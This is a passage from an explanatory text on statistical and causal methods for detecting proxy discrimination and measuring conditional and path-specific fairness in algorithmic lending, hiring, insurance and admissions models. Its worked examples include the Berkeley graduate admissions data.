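association = 1 − [*H*(*X* | *Z*) + *H*(*Z* | *X*)] / *H*(*X*, *Z*),

where *X* is the result of the calculation, *Z* is the protected attribute and *H* measures uncertainty. *H*(*X* | *Z*), for example, is the uncertainty that remains about *X* once we know *Z*. The association is 1 only if each variable determines the other.

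This definition is stricter than most because it requires prediction to work in both directions. Tschantz illustrates it with a gym that has separate changing rooms for men and women. A person's sex can be predicted from their locker number, but their locker number can't be predicted from their sex, so the number is not a perfect proxy. The changing room, which the model could work out from the number, is a perfect proxy because it and sex can each be predicted from the other. Datta and colleagues want to avoid condemning a whole set of inputs just because someone could extract the attribute from it.

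They measure use by how often the decision would change if the model replaced one person's result for that calculation with that of another person chosen at random. A calculation counts as proxy use if it exceeds the auditor's thresholds for both measures. Someone must then judge whether that use is acceptable, which is outside the method's scope.

One test of the method used a decision tree trained on the Adult data without the sex attribute, treating a high predicted income as loan approval. The tree split first on relationship status, which is a near-perfect proxy for sex in these census records and strongly influenced the outcome. In a smaller set of 125 Japanese credit applications, a tree trained without sex had an overall association with sex of only 0.005. Its first split, on whether the applicant was jobless, had a still weak association of 0.020, and a lender could probably justify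 asking about employment.

The method needs full access to the model. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable requirements for proxy use, because a proxy's effect can cancel out before it reaches the output. Their method can still miss many weak proxies that matter only in combination, and the number of possible calculations can become too large to search.

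### Searching combinations of features

For linear models, in which the score is a weighted sum, the search is much easier. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* defines a component of the model as any sum that includes between none and all of each weighted feature:

*P* = α₁β₁*X*₁ + … + αₙβₙ*Xₙ*, with every α between 0 and 1.

Here the *X*s are the features and the βs are the model's weights. The component's association with the attribute is the squared correlation between the two. Its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's output.

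Suppose a hiring model adds 2 points for each year of an applicant's age on leaving education and 1 point for each year since then. Neither feature alone gives the applicant's age, but half of the first term plus all of the second equals it, so this component has an association of 1 with age. If the two features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 3 and 10 years, the component's influence is 109/136, or 0.80.

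The researchers' algorithm sets a minimum association with the protected attribute and looks for the most influential component that meets it. It took less than a second in their experiments. They applied it to a model that predicts violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 features, none of which directly measured race. The single feature most closely associated with a community's racial make-up had an association of 0.73. A combination of 58 features reached 0.85 and had an influence of 0.34. Another component varied 14.5 times as much as the model's whole output, because other features cancelled most of its effect.

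The method can also exempt one feature that the auditor accepts as a good reason for different scores. A proxy is then excused if it is no longer a proxy once the auditor removes the exempt feature, and if it is not much more closely associated with the attribute than the exempt feature is. The second condition keeps the exemption from covering a stronger proxy made by combining the exempt feature with others.

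The researchers tried this on an approximation of a Chicago police model that predicted who would be involved in a shooting. The proxies for race were weak from the start. No component with an association of 0.04 or more had an influence above 0.05. Once the researchers exempted gang membership, no remaining proxy had an association with race as high as 0.033, so much of what they had found came from that one feature. Whether that is reassuring depends on how accurately the police record gang membership, because exempting a feature also exempts any bias in how officials recorded it.

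### Whether the feature predicts anything by itself

A feature may be able to stand in for the protected attribute, and the model may use it that way, even if the feature is also a good predictor in its own right. An auditor can separate these roles by fitting the model with and without the protected attribute and comparing each feature's weight. Statisticians call the change in weight omitted-variable bias.

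Take an insurer that predicts each driver's yearly claims in euros. Claims rise by 5 for each thousand kilometres driven and by 20 for men:

claims = *a* + 5 × distance + 20 × male.

Men also drive further. If the auditor regresses an indicator that is 1 for men and 0 for women on distance, the slope is 0.05, so each extra thousand kilometres makes a driver 5 percentage points more likely to be a man. When the insurer drops sex, distance takes over part of its role, and its weight becomes

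5 + 20 × 0.05 = 6.

One of the six units stands in for sex. A woman who drives 10,000 kilometres more than another woman pays €60 more, and €10 of that is because people who drive more are more often men.

| Model without the attribute | Feature | Weight with the attribute included | Part that stands in for it | Weight without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer, distance only | Each 1,000 km | 5 | 20 × 0.05 = 1 | 6 |
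| Insurer, distance and height | Each 1,000 km | 5 | 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Insurer, distance and height | Each cm of height | 0 | 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Invented lender | Long repayment record | 26 | −26.4 × 0.417 = −11 | 15 |

When there are several features, the auditor regresses the attribute on all of them at once. In the second version of the insurer's model, height adds no predictive power once sex is included, so its whole weight in the model stands in for sex. Adding height also reduces the part of distance's weight that stands in for sex, because height is a better sign of sex than distance is. The result for height matches the European Commission's guidance, which accepts features that are risk factors in their own right but doesn't accept height or body weight in car insurance.

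The lender's model shows the opposite effect. With age included and a single weight for everyone, a long repayment record would be worth 26 points. Without age, it is worth 15, because long records have absorbed 11 points of the age penalty. The test therefore identifies the repayment record as a proxy, even though the lender has good reason to use it. The 26-point estimate is still too low, since a long record raises anyone's chance of repaying by 30 points. Adding age separates the record from the age penalty but does not correct the faulty target.

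In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) describes an extreme case in which a bank predicts default from whether applicants have changed their surname and how many joint accounts they hold. Each feature explains half the variation in default. When a statistician adds marital status, it explains all the variation, leaving nothing for the other two features to explain. Fagan argues that decision-makers should drop proxies if they can do so without losing accuracy, and that given two equally accurate models, they should choose the one that depends less on proxies overall. If the model that depends less on proxies is slightly less accurate, lawmakers could cap how much proxy power they allow.

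This is good advice for features like surname changes and height, but not for the lender's repayment record or the account-age feature in the Federal Reserve's study, which needed more weight. Those two features need their weights corrected, which means rebuilding the model.

Tschantz points out that the comparison can also give arbitrary answers when two features carry the same information. Ridge regression, a common fitting method, gives two identical features a weight of 0.5 each when both are available, but gives either one a weight of 1 when it is alone, so each looks like a proxy for the other. In such cases the auditor cannot tell from the data whether one feature is a proxy for the other, and needs to know how the features relate to the outcome in the world.

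### The input accountability test

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, propose a stricter test based on US employment law. It aims to stop a model from penalising members of a protected group who are otherwise qualified in the characteristic the decision-maker legitimately wants. The auditor regresses each feature on that characteristic. The feature fails if the residual, the part the characteristic does not explain, correlates with the protected attribute.

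The accountancy firm's rule on gaps clearly fails. Thirty per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men have a gap, although the two groups would do almost equally well in the tax test. If gaps depended only on tax knowledge, about 20 per cent of each sex would have one. Even among the applicants who would pass the test, 27 per cent of the women have a gap, compared with 9 per cent of the men. The rule therefore rejects qualified women about three times as often as qualified men.

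In a credit model presented in slides on the work, pseudo-R², a measure of fit, fell from 0.108 to 0.1054. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that the test produces workable results for firms, at least in that application.

The test may be too strict when outcomes depend heavily on chance, as most do. A driver's claims in one year explain little of the variation in how far drivers travel. The part of distance that claims don't explain would still be larger for men, so distance would fail the test, even though five-sixths of its weight has nothing to do with sex. The test works best when the firm has a good measure of the quality it wants, as the accountants do. If the only measure is a manager's biased rating, the test could pass a feature because that feature tracks the bias.

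### Comparing explanations between groups

An auditor can compare how the model arrives at its scores for different groups, instead of testing features one at a time. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) does this with Shapley values, which divide each person's score into contributions from individual features. The auditor trains a second model, called an inspector, to predict the protected attribute from these contributions alone. Ferrara, who co-developed the method, argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) that if the inspector does better than chance, the model treats the groups differently, even if their outcomes are the same.

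For example, a hiring model might give 10 points for military service and 10 for a nursing diploma. Half the men and none of the women have served, while half the women and none of the men have the diploma. Half of each sex scores 10 and the rest score 0, so the model satisfies demographic parity. But anyone with points for military service must be a man. If the best possible inspector saw the points each feature contributed for one man and one woman chosen at random, it would rank the man as more likely to be male 87.5 per cent of the time, counting each tie as half a correct ranking. If it saw only their total scores, it could do no better than 50 per cent.

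This method can find proxies whose effects cancel out, and it doesn't need the true outcomes, so an auditor can run it on new applicants. However, it also flags justified differences. The features' contributions add up to the score, so if they have the same distribution in both groups, the scores must too. A model can therefore pass only if it satisfies demographic parity.

The invented lender would fail this test even if it scored applicants only on their real chance of repaying. Eighty per cent of its older applicants and 40 per cent of its younger ones have long records, so an inspector given only the points for those records would identify an applicant's age group correctly 70 per cent of the time. To find differences that the record does not explain, the auditor has to compare older and younger applicants with the same records.

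## Comparing people who are alike in the relevant respects

When the invented lender's model uses age as an input, older applicants score 20 or 30 points lower than younger ones with the same repayment record, so the record can't explain the difference. Such comparisons test for conditional parity, which holds when, among people with the same values of chosen explanatory variables, predictions have the same distribution in every group. An explanatory variable is one the auditor accepts as a good reason for different predictions, even though its values differ across groups.

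Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, define it as

*L*(*X* | *A* = *a*, *Z* = *z*) = *L*(*X* | *A* = *a*′, *Z* = *z*) for all groups *a* and *a*′.

Here *X* is the prediction, *A* is the protected attribute, *Z* is the set of explanatory variables, and *L* means "the distribution of". If a score meets this condition, so does any decision that depends only on the score, such as approving everyone above a cutoff. With no explanatory variables, the condition becomes demographic parity. If *Z* is the outcome, it becomes equalised odds, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Equalised odds is only as reliable as the record of the outcome, so it would not help the invented lender.

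Ritov and colleagues argue that every claim of discrimination compares people who are alike in the relevant respects. A woman at a consulting firm who says that she earns less than men in her position accepts that the firm may pay senior staff more. If she compared all the firm's women with all its men, she would be assuming that position doesn't justify a difference in pay. The choice of what to hold equal is easy to overlook when a statistic compares whole groups. The American Civil Liberties Union reported that Black adults in Washington State were 2.8 times as likely as white adults to face a misdemeanour cannabis charge. Ritov and colleagues object that this figure alone can't show that the police target Black people, because the groups might use cannabis at different rates.

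### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44 per cent of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study and 35 per cent of the 4,321 women. An associate dean feared a lawsuit, and the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues investigated. When they compared applicants to the same department, they found no general pattern of bias against women.

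| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted (%) | Women admitted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62 | 82 |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63 | 68 |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37 | 34 |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33 | 35 |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28 | 24 |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6 | 7 |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45 | 30 |

Half the men but only 7 per cent of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) removes the effect of these choices by averaging each sex's admission rates across departments, weighting each department by its total number of applicants, men and women together. The men's average is then 39 per cent and the women's 43 per cent.

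That four-point lead for women comes almost entirely from department A, which has the largest weight although only 108 women applied there. If we weight the departments by where the women applied, the lead disappears. The six departments admitted 557 women, and would have admitted 555 at the men's rates. The table is good evidence against a general bias towards men within departments, but weak evidence of a bias towards women.

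*Fair Enough?* reads the case causally, with department choice as a step between sex and admission, and concludes that the committees did not discriminate directly. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, consider the question far from resolved. One reason is the statistician William Kruskal's objection to Bickel in the 1970s that an unrecorded factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both the choice of department and the admission decision.

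Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to one department. Many weaker women are deterred from applying, so 80 of the women are well qualified, compared with 40 of the men. The committee admits 80 per cent of the well-qualified men, 55 per cent of the well-qualified women and 30 per cent of everyone else. It therefore admits 50 men and 50 women, despite the 25-point gap between well-qualified men and well-qualified women. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) tested the six departments' figures while allowing for a hidden factor such as qualification. They concluded that the data leave the committees' fairness "undecidable".

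### Dividing a gap into explained and unexplained parts

Berkeley's overall gap between men's and women's admission rates disappeared when Bickel's team compared applicants to the same department. More often, such a comparison leaves part of the gap. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to a university that uses a model to decide whom to admit.

| Programme | Women applying | Men applying | Women admitted | Men admitted |
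|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 800 | 200 | 120 (15%) | 50 (25%) |
| Computing | 200 | 800 | 70 (35%) | 360 (45%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 190 (19%) | 410 (41%) |

The overall gap is 22 points. Some of it arises because most women apply to medicine, which is harder to enter, and some because the model favours men in both programmes. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, from which this example comes, calculate what the gap would be if each programme admitted women and men at the same rate. They take that rate to be the average of the two existing ones, which is 20 per cent for medicine and 40 per cent for computing. The explained difference is then the sum, over the programmes, of

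(share of men applying − share of women applying) × common admission rate,

or (0.2 − 0.8) × 20 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 40 = 12 points. The remaining 10 points are the unexplained difference, which Žliobaitė and colleagues count as discrimination.

Instead of the average, the university could use the rate for all applicants to each programme as the common rate, which is 17 per cent for medicine and 43 per cent for computing. The explained part would then rise to 15.6 points and the unexplained part would fall to 6.4. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject this option because the bias has already lowered the rate for medicine, where most applicants are women, and raised the rate for computing.

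They justify the average with a simple account of how the bias arose. Each applicant takes a test scored from 1 to 100, and fair pass marks of 80 for medicine and 60 for computing would admit 20 and 40 per cent of applicants. Biased decision-makers in effect take 5 points off every woman's score and add 5 to every man's, which produces the four admission rates in the table. If the bias arose this way, the average recovers the fair rate. But using the average would also require 30 more places in medicine and 30 fewer in computing, which is impossible if class sizes are fixed.

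The average is wrong if the bias hurts one group without helping the other. The invented lender's staff penalised older applicants but didn't favour younger ones, so the younger applicants' scores are the fair ones. Those scores give the split of 12 points and 28, while the averaging formula gives 10 and 26. The error is small here, but an auditor who doesn't know how the bias arose can't tell how large the error is.

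An overall gap can even favour the group that the model disadvantages. If the women and men in the example swapped programmes, so that 80 per cent of the men chose medicine, the model would admit 31 per cent of women and 29 per cent of men, although women's admission rate would still be 10 percentage points lower than men's in each programme.

Conditional parity is also not enough on its own. Suppose the university trained an unaware model on these decisions, and it admitted 17 per cent of all medicine applicants and 43 per cent of all computing applicants. Women and men in the same programme would have equal chances, so the model would satisfy conditional parity. Yet the overall gap would be 15.6 points, 3.6 points more than the fair rates would produce, because the model would turn the old bias against women into a bias against everyone who applied to medicine. Žliobaitė and colleagues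 therefore require the right admission rate within each programme as well as equal rates for women and men.

### Conditional demographic disparity

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) proposes a measure for European courts that compares the protected group's share of rejected applicants with its share of successful ones. In an example where women make up 810 of the 1,400 people rejected and 190 of the 600 admitted, the demographic disparity is 0.579 − 0.317 = 0.262.

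For conditional demographic disparity, the auditor repeats the calculation within each programme and averages the results, weighting each programme by its number of applicants.

| Programme | Women's share of rejected | Women's share of admitted | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 680/830 = 0.819 | 120/170 = 0.706 | 0.113 |
| Computing | 130/570 = 0.228 | 70/430 = 0.163 | 0.065 |
| Weighted average | 0.524 | 0.434 | 0.089 |

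Holding programme equal reduces the disparity from 0.262 to about 0.089. Wachter and colleagues report that, at Berkeley, women made up 46 per cent of the people the six departments rejected and 32 per cent of those they admitted. After conditioning on department, women made up 40 per cent of those rejected and 42 per cent of those admitted.

Wachter and colleagues want this measure to replace a test they find implicit in many European judgments. Under that test, a rule looks discriminatory only if the protected group makes up most of the people who lose out and a minority of those who benefit. The test worked fairly well in early sex discrimination cases, where the groups were about the same size, but it gives small minorities little protection. Suppose a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees adopts a rule that harms all 10 Black employees and 10 of the white ones. Black employees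 are only half of those harmed, so the rule passes. Berkeley's overall figures also pass, because women were fewer than half of the people rejected.

Wachter and colleagues claim that their measure fits EU law, mainly because the Court of Justice, at its most careful, has called for comparing both the advantaged and the disadvantaged groups. They also prefer reporting the size of a disparity to testing its statistical significance, since a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a system that affects millions of people. They do not claim that the measure can show whether a disparity is illegal. Courts would still have to decide which factors to hold equal and how much disparity is too much.

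The size of the measure needs care, however. Within any set of applicants,

disparity = gap × *w*(1 − *w*) / [*r*(1 − *r*)],

where *gap* is the difference between the men's and women's admission rates, *w* is women's share of the applicants and *r* is the overall admission rate. Medicine and computing have the same 10-point gap, but medicine's disparity is larger because it admits fewer people. The measure also shrinks when the protected group is small. If 100 women and 1,900 men applied and the university admitted 19 and 41 per cent of them, the overall disparity would be 0.044 instead of 0.262. A threshold based on the measure's size would therefore bring back some of the unfairness to minorities that Wachter and colleagues criticise in the older test. Reporting the admission rates next to it avoids this.

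Conditioning can also lead a court to excuse an employer too early. A court that saw only the conditional figure, 0.089, would have accepted programme as a good reason before the university had given the justification EU law requires. The court should see both figures, the unconditional one as evidence of a disadvantage and the conditional one as part of the university's answer. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, likewise conclude from experiments with both kinds of measure that legal fairness depends on the case and on the justification offered.

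### What happens when a model removes the whole gap

Suppose the university adjusted its model to admit 30 per cent of each sex overall, by raising women's chances by 11 percentage points in both programmes and lowering men's by 11. It would then admit 26 per cent of female and 14 per cent of male applicants to medicine, and 46 per cent of female and 34 per cent of male applicants to computing. The women's 10-point disadvantage within each programme would become a 12-point advantage, which Žliobaitė and colleagues call reverse discrimination. This advantage equals the explained difference, because the adjustment has removed that difference along with the unexplained one.

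They looked for the same effect in real data, using 15,696 of the Adult census records. The models predicted who had a high income, and each of the other attributes was treated in turn as explanatory. The women in these data worked an average of 36.4 hours a week and the men 42.4, so hours explained some of the difference in income. Age also explained some of it. Race explained none, because it is almost unrelated to sex.

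Deleting sex from the data left much of the unexplained difference in place. The researchers then tried two older methods that aim for equal overall rates. One changes some of the recorded outcomes, and the other deletes some records and duplicates others. Both removed the overall gap, but the results then favored women over men with the same marital status. The reversals were smaller among people of the same age or with the same working hours. In a Dutch census sample of 60,420 people, where the models predicted who worked in a well-paid occupation, both methods overcorrected among people with the same level of education.

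Equal overall rates can therefore create a new disadvantage, but how serious it was here depends on what counts as an explanation. The reversal was largest for marital status, which is a doubtful reason to predict a lower income for anyone. The results for working hours and education are more convincing, though the reversals were smaller. When the researchers applied versions of the same methods separately to each group of similar people, the unexplained difference in the Adult data fell almost to zero in nearly every test. The results for the Dutch data were worse. Accuracy fell by at most 5 per cent, measured against the original records, which still contained the discrimination.

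Many developers would not notice such a reversal. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) reviews 33 methods for reducing bias and lists the five measures of group fairness that appeared most often. Some of the five compare people with the same recorded outcome, but none compares people who share the same value of a separate explanatory variable.

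### Choosing what to hold equal

Žliobaitė and colleagues require an explanatory variable to be related to the protected attribute and to carry objective information about the outcome. An auditor can check both conditions in the data. In the Adult data, a person's relationship to the householder meets both and explains a large part of the income gap. But it is also the strongest proxy for sex in those data, so holding it equal largely means holding sex equal. The researchers therefore leave the choice of explanatory variables to the law or to experts in the field. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Who Should Be Generated?* that a standard of comparison needs a defence from outside the data, however accurately it has been measured.

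The choice can determine the whole result. Suppose the university's model does not use an applicant's sex but marks down anyone who has taken a break of a year or more from education. In medicine, it admits 10 per cent of applicants who have taken a break and 30 per cent of those who have not. In computing, it admits 30 and 50 per cent. In each programme, three-quarters of the women and a quarter of the men have taken a break. These figures reproduce every admission rate in the original example, and the auditor can divide the 22-point gap in four ways.

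| What the auditor holds equal | Explained (points) | Unexplained (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 22 |
| Breaks | 10 | 12 |
| Programme | 12 | 10 |
| Programme and breaks | 22 | 0 |

A university that wanted a clean report would choose the last row. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, warn that decision-makers can manipulate the result in this way, and they too would leave the choice to domain experts or law officers. It also helps if the auditor fixes the list of variables before seeing any results and publishes the unexplained difference for every defensible list.

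Whether breaks belong on the list depends on facts outside the table. If students who have taken a break fail their courses more often, the university has some reason to consider breaks, but it would still have to justify the size of the deduction, as the accountancy firm would for employment gaps. If they do as well as other students, the 10-point deduction is unjustified, and holding breaks equal in the comparison hides it.

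An auditor who keeps adding variables to hold equal will eventually explain away any gap. An unaware model gives the same score to any two people with the same inputs, so it always satisfies conditional parity if the auditor holds all its inputs equal. Ritov and colleagues call conditional parity vacuous when the explanatory variables include proxies for the protected attribute. They mention car insurers that charged more in mostly minority neighbourhoods. An auditor who held postcode equal would clear those insurers without examining whether postcode was a good reason for the higher prices.

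A variable can also be a product of discrimination. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men are equally able, but a university's staff rate 500 of the men and only 300 of the women as promising. A model then admits 60 per cent of the promising applicants and 20 per cent of the others, so it admits 40 per cent of the men and 32 per cent of the women. The staff's bias caused this whole 8-point gap, yet the gap disappears when men and women with the same rating are compared. City Journal's *How to Detect Discrimination* makes this argument about a racially biased hiring test, where leaving the test score out of the analysis would measure the bias better than including it. It adds that the competing expert reports in the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions ran into similar difficulties. Among other things, the experts disagreed about whether to control for the "personal rating" that Harvard's staff gave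 each applicant.

Berkeley's departments are a harder case, because the committees did not choose where women applied. Bickel and his colleagues did not treat women's choices of department as free of discrimination. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out that they described women as "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards more crowded and less well-funded fields. It makes sense to hold department equal when judging the admissions committees, who could not have changed what happened to applicants at school. It does not make sense when asking whether women had a fair chance of a graduate education, because the difference in choices is part of what is being measured. The same would apply to the 12 explained points in the example if schools had steered girls away from computing.

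Using many variables, even well-chosen ones, divides the applicants into groups too small to compare reliably. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 possible groups, which is fewer than two people per group on average for the university's 2,000 applicants. Estimates become imprecise with far fewer groups than that. The 10-point gap among all 1,000 medicine applicants has a margin of error of about 6.5 points. If the auditor divides them into ten groups, each with 80 women and 20 men, the margin in each group is about 20 points, and a real 10-point gap would usually look like chance. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) concludes that conditional parity works best when only one measurable attribute should affect the decision.

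Testing many small groups also produces false alarms, as testing many pairs of features does. Wachter and colleagues advise testing one group on its own only if there was already good reason to suspect discrimination in that group, and otherwise averaging over all the groups, as in the calculation for the two programmes.

Another remedy is to compare people who are similar but not identical. Žliobaitė and colleagues used a standard clustering method to sort the Adult records into 5 to 16 clusters. They left sex, relationship, marital status, occupation and income out of the clustering so that it would not simply separate women from men. Methods that equalised the overall rates again removed more than the unexplained difference, while the versions that worked within clusters removed almost exactly that difference. But the clusters were broad, so a woman and a man in the same cluster could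 still differ in hours or education, and part of any difference between them might have a good explanation.

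## Separating allowed from disallowed causal paths

Whether the university in the admissions example should compare men and women within the same programme depends on why more women than men applied to medicine. The auditor can't learn the reason from the counts of applicants and admissions, so has to make assumptions about it. A causal diagram records these assumptions so that others can check them, and lets the auditor calculate what follows from them.

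Each variable in a causal diagram is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. The simplest diagram of the university has three arrows:

- sex → programme
- programme → admission
- sex → admission

A causal path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. One path leads directly from sex to admission, and another runs through programme, which makes programme a mediator, a variable that passes on part of the attribute's effect. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of a defendant's birthplace, which can be linked to race and can also influence a court's risk score. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, and often a strong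 one, because it means that one variable has no effect on the other.

### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, describe two ways to judge the paths in a causal diagram. The sceptical viewpoint treats every path from the protected attribute to the prediction as suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable, a variable that the attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. If an applicant's choice of programme is a resolving variable, only the direct arrow from sex to admission is a problem. The benevolent viewpoint accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name, that we think should not affect the prediction. The choice of viewpoint matters most for variables that nobody has considered, since paths through them are suspect by default under the first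 and acceptable by default under the second.

A proxy in this sense has to be something the attribute causes. A first name can be a proxy for sex, because parents choose it after learning the child's sex, but not for age. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, asked how a proxy differs from any other variable that isn't resolving. The two look the same in the diagram, and Kilbertus and colleagues accept that a proxy is a variable downstream of the attribute that someone has chosen to label a proxy.

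Their analysis does show why deleting a proxy can fail. Suppose employers' prejudice means that a female-sounding name costs an applicant two interview invitations over her career, and a hiring model awards 3 points for each past invitation. If the employer deletes names from the model, these applicants still lose 6 points because of their names. In a linear model that gives a proxy the weight *λ*ₚ and another feature the weight *λ*ₓ, the proxy has no overall effect only if

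*λ*ₚ = −*λ*ₓ*β*,

where *β* is the proxy's effect on the other feature. Here *β* is −2 and *λ*ₓ is 3, so the model would have to add 6 points for a female-sounding name. That correction would be legally risky for an employer, since it treats applicants differently because of a sign of their sex. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that deletion is enough if the proxy doesn't affect any other feature.

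Sometimes a label for a whole variable is too crude. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler et al., 2022) gives the example of a college where race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect test scores in two ways. Better schooling raises scores by preparing students for college, while access to test coaching raises scores without improving preparation. The college might accept the effect of race through preparation but not through coaching, but labelling the test score a resolving variable would allow both.

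*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) labels causal paths, rather than variables, as allowed or disallowed. It defines a decision as fair to a person if the decision would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different along the disallowed paths only. For a woman who applied to medicine, the auditor asks whether the model would have admitted her if it had treated her as a man and she had still applied to medicine. Counterfactual fairness, an earlier standard, disallows every path, so the auditor would also have to account for the fact that, as a man, she would probably have chosen computing.

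### Measuring the effect along each path

Plečko and Bareinboim, in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), want auditors to measure how much of a disparity comes from each causal mechanism. Their standard fairness model sorts variables into the protected attribute *A*, the confounders *Z*, the mediators *W* and the outcome *Y*. In the admissions example, *A* is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, and *W* is the programme. *Y*(1, *W*(0)) is the outcome if the university treated someone as a man but they chose a programme as a woman would. The three effects are then

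direct effect = *E*[*Y*(1, *W*(0))] − *E*[*Y*(0, *W*(0))],

indirect effect = *E*[*Y*(0, *W*(1))] − *E*[*Y*(0, *W*(0))],

spurious effect = *E*[*Y*(0) | *A* = 1] − *E*[*Y*(0) | *A* = 0],

where *E* is an average. *Y*(0) is the outcome if someone were a woman in every respect that sex affects, including the choice of programme.

Women's actual admission rate is 19 per cent. If the university admitted women at men's rates in each programme but their programme choices stayed the same, the rate would be 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 45 = 29 per cent, so the direct effect is 10 points. If women chose programmes as men do but the university kept admitting them at women's rates, the rate would be 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 35 = 31 per cent, so the indirect effect is 12 points. The spurious effect is zero because this diagram has no confounders. It would be nonzero if, for example, the university recruited men and women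 in different regions and region affected admission.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the 22-point gap only because men's advantage is the same in both programmes. In the invented lender's model, by contrast, a long repayment record is worth 30 points to a younger applicant and 20 to an older one. Changing age along the direct path gives a penalty of 24 points for people with younger applicants' records and 28 points for people with older applicants' records. The older group's longer records are worth 8 points at that group's rates and 12 at the younger group's. The 16-point gap is therefore either 24 minus 8 or 28 minus 12. Both splits are correct, so an auditor should state which one a report uses.

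The auditor must next decide which effects to allow. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), Plečko and Bareinboim do this with a business-necessity set. Effects in the set should be the same size in the model's predictions as in the true outcome, and all other effects should be zero in the predictions. *Fair Enough?* notes that their framework can also handle several confounders and mediators separately, and that any of them can be a business necessity.

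Requiring allowed effects to match the true outcome rules out a fault that a ban on disallowed paths would permit. For example, the lender's model without age no longer used age directly, but it gave older applicants only half the lead that their longer records justified.

A cutoff can turn a small difference between groups into a large one. Suppose everyone who applies to one programme has a 49 per cent chance of graduating and everyone who applies to another has a 51 per cent chance. A model that admits only people with a chance above 50 per cent turns a 2-point difference in graduation chances into a 100-point difference in admission rates. *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes weak business necessity, which allows the original difference but not the amount added by the cutoff, from strong business necessity, which allows both.

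### How the assumptions change the result

If schools steered women into medicine, the path through programme is no longer allowed, so all 22 points count as discrimination, even though the arithmetic is unchanged.

Steering may also explain only part of the difference. Suppose that half the women, rather than 80 per cent, would have chosen medicine without advisers' influence. The auditor can add advice to the diagram and disallow the path sex → advice → programme → admission, while still allowing sex to affect programme in other ways. When effects add up, as in Chiappa and Gillam's linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the effects along its arrows. The advice moved 30 per cent of the women out of computing, where the chance of admission is 20 points higher, so this path accounts for 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. This brings the disallowed total to 16 points and the allowed total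 to 6.

A hidden common cause is a worse problem because it makes the arithmetic wrong. Suppose the university's model ignores sex and uses only programme and an entrance exam result that the auditor hasn't seen. Four hundred women and 400 men have strong results.

| Applicants | Women | Men | Admitted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, strong exam | 400 | 200 | 25 |
| Medicine, weak exam | 400 | 0 | 5 |
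| Computing, strong exam | 0 | 200 | 75 |
| Computing, weak exam | 200 | 600 | 35 |

These numbers reproduce every admission rate in the original example. In medicine, the model admits 15 per cent of women and 25 per cent of men only because every man who applied there had a strong result. An auditor who compared women and men within each programme would report a direct effect of 10 points, even though the true direct effect is zero. Since women and men did equally well in the exam, the whole 22-point gap comes from their different choices of programme.

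No statistic calculated from the original counts can distinguish this university from one that favours men. Kilbertus and colleagues prove more generally that no test based only on the joint distribution of the data can always determine whether a prediction contains unresolved discrimination, even when everyone agrees which variables are resolving.

Researchers say that a path effect is identifiable when the diagram and the data together determine its size. If the auditor obtains the exam results, the direct and indirect effects become identifiable through a formula that Chiappa and Gillam give:

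*E*[*Y*(*a*, *W*(*a*′))] = Σ *E*[*Y* | *a*, *w*, *c*] × *P*(*w* | *a*′, *c*) × *P*(*c*).

Here *c* is the exam result, *w* is the programme, and the sum covers every combination of the two. The formula is valid only if no other hidden factor affects both programme and admission, and the auditor cannot confirm that from the data alone.

### Causal and legal meanings of "direct"

*Mind the Gap* interprets the US ban on disparate treatment as a ban on direct effects. *Causal Fairness Analysis* assesses disparate impact by measuring the disparity that comes from mechanisms not covered by business necessity. Both are helpful approximations, but a direct effect in a causal diagram is not the same as direct discrimination in law.

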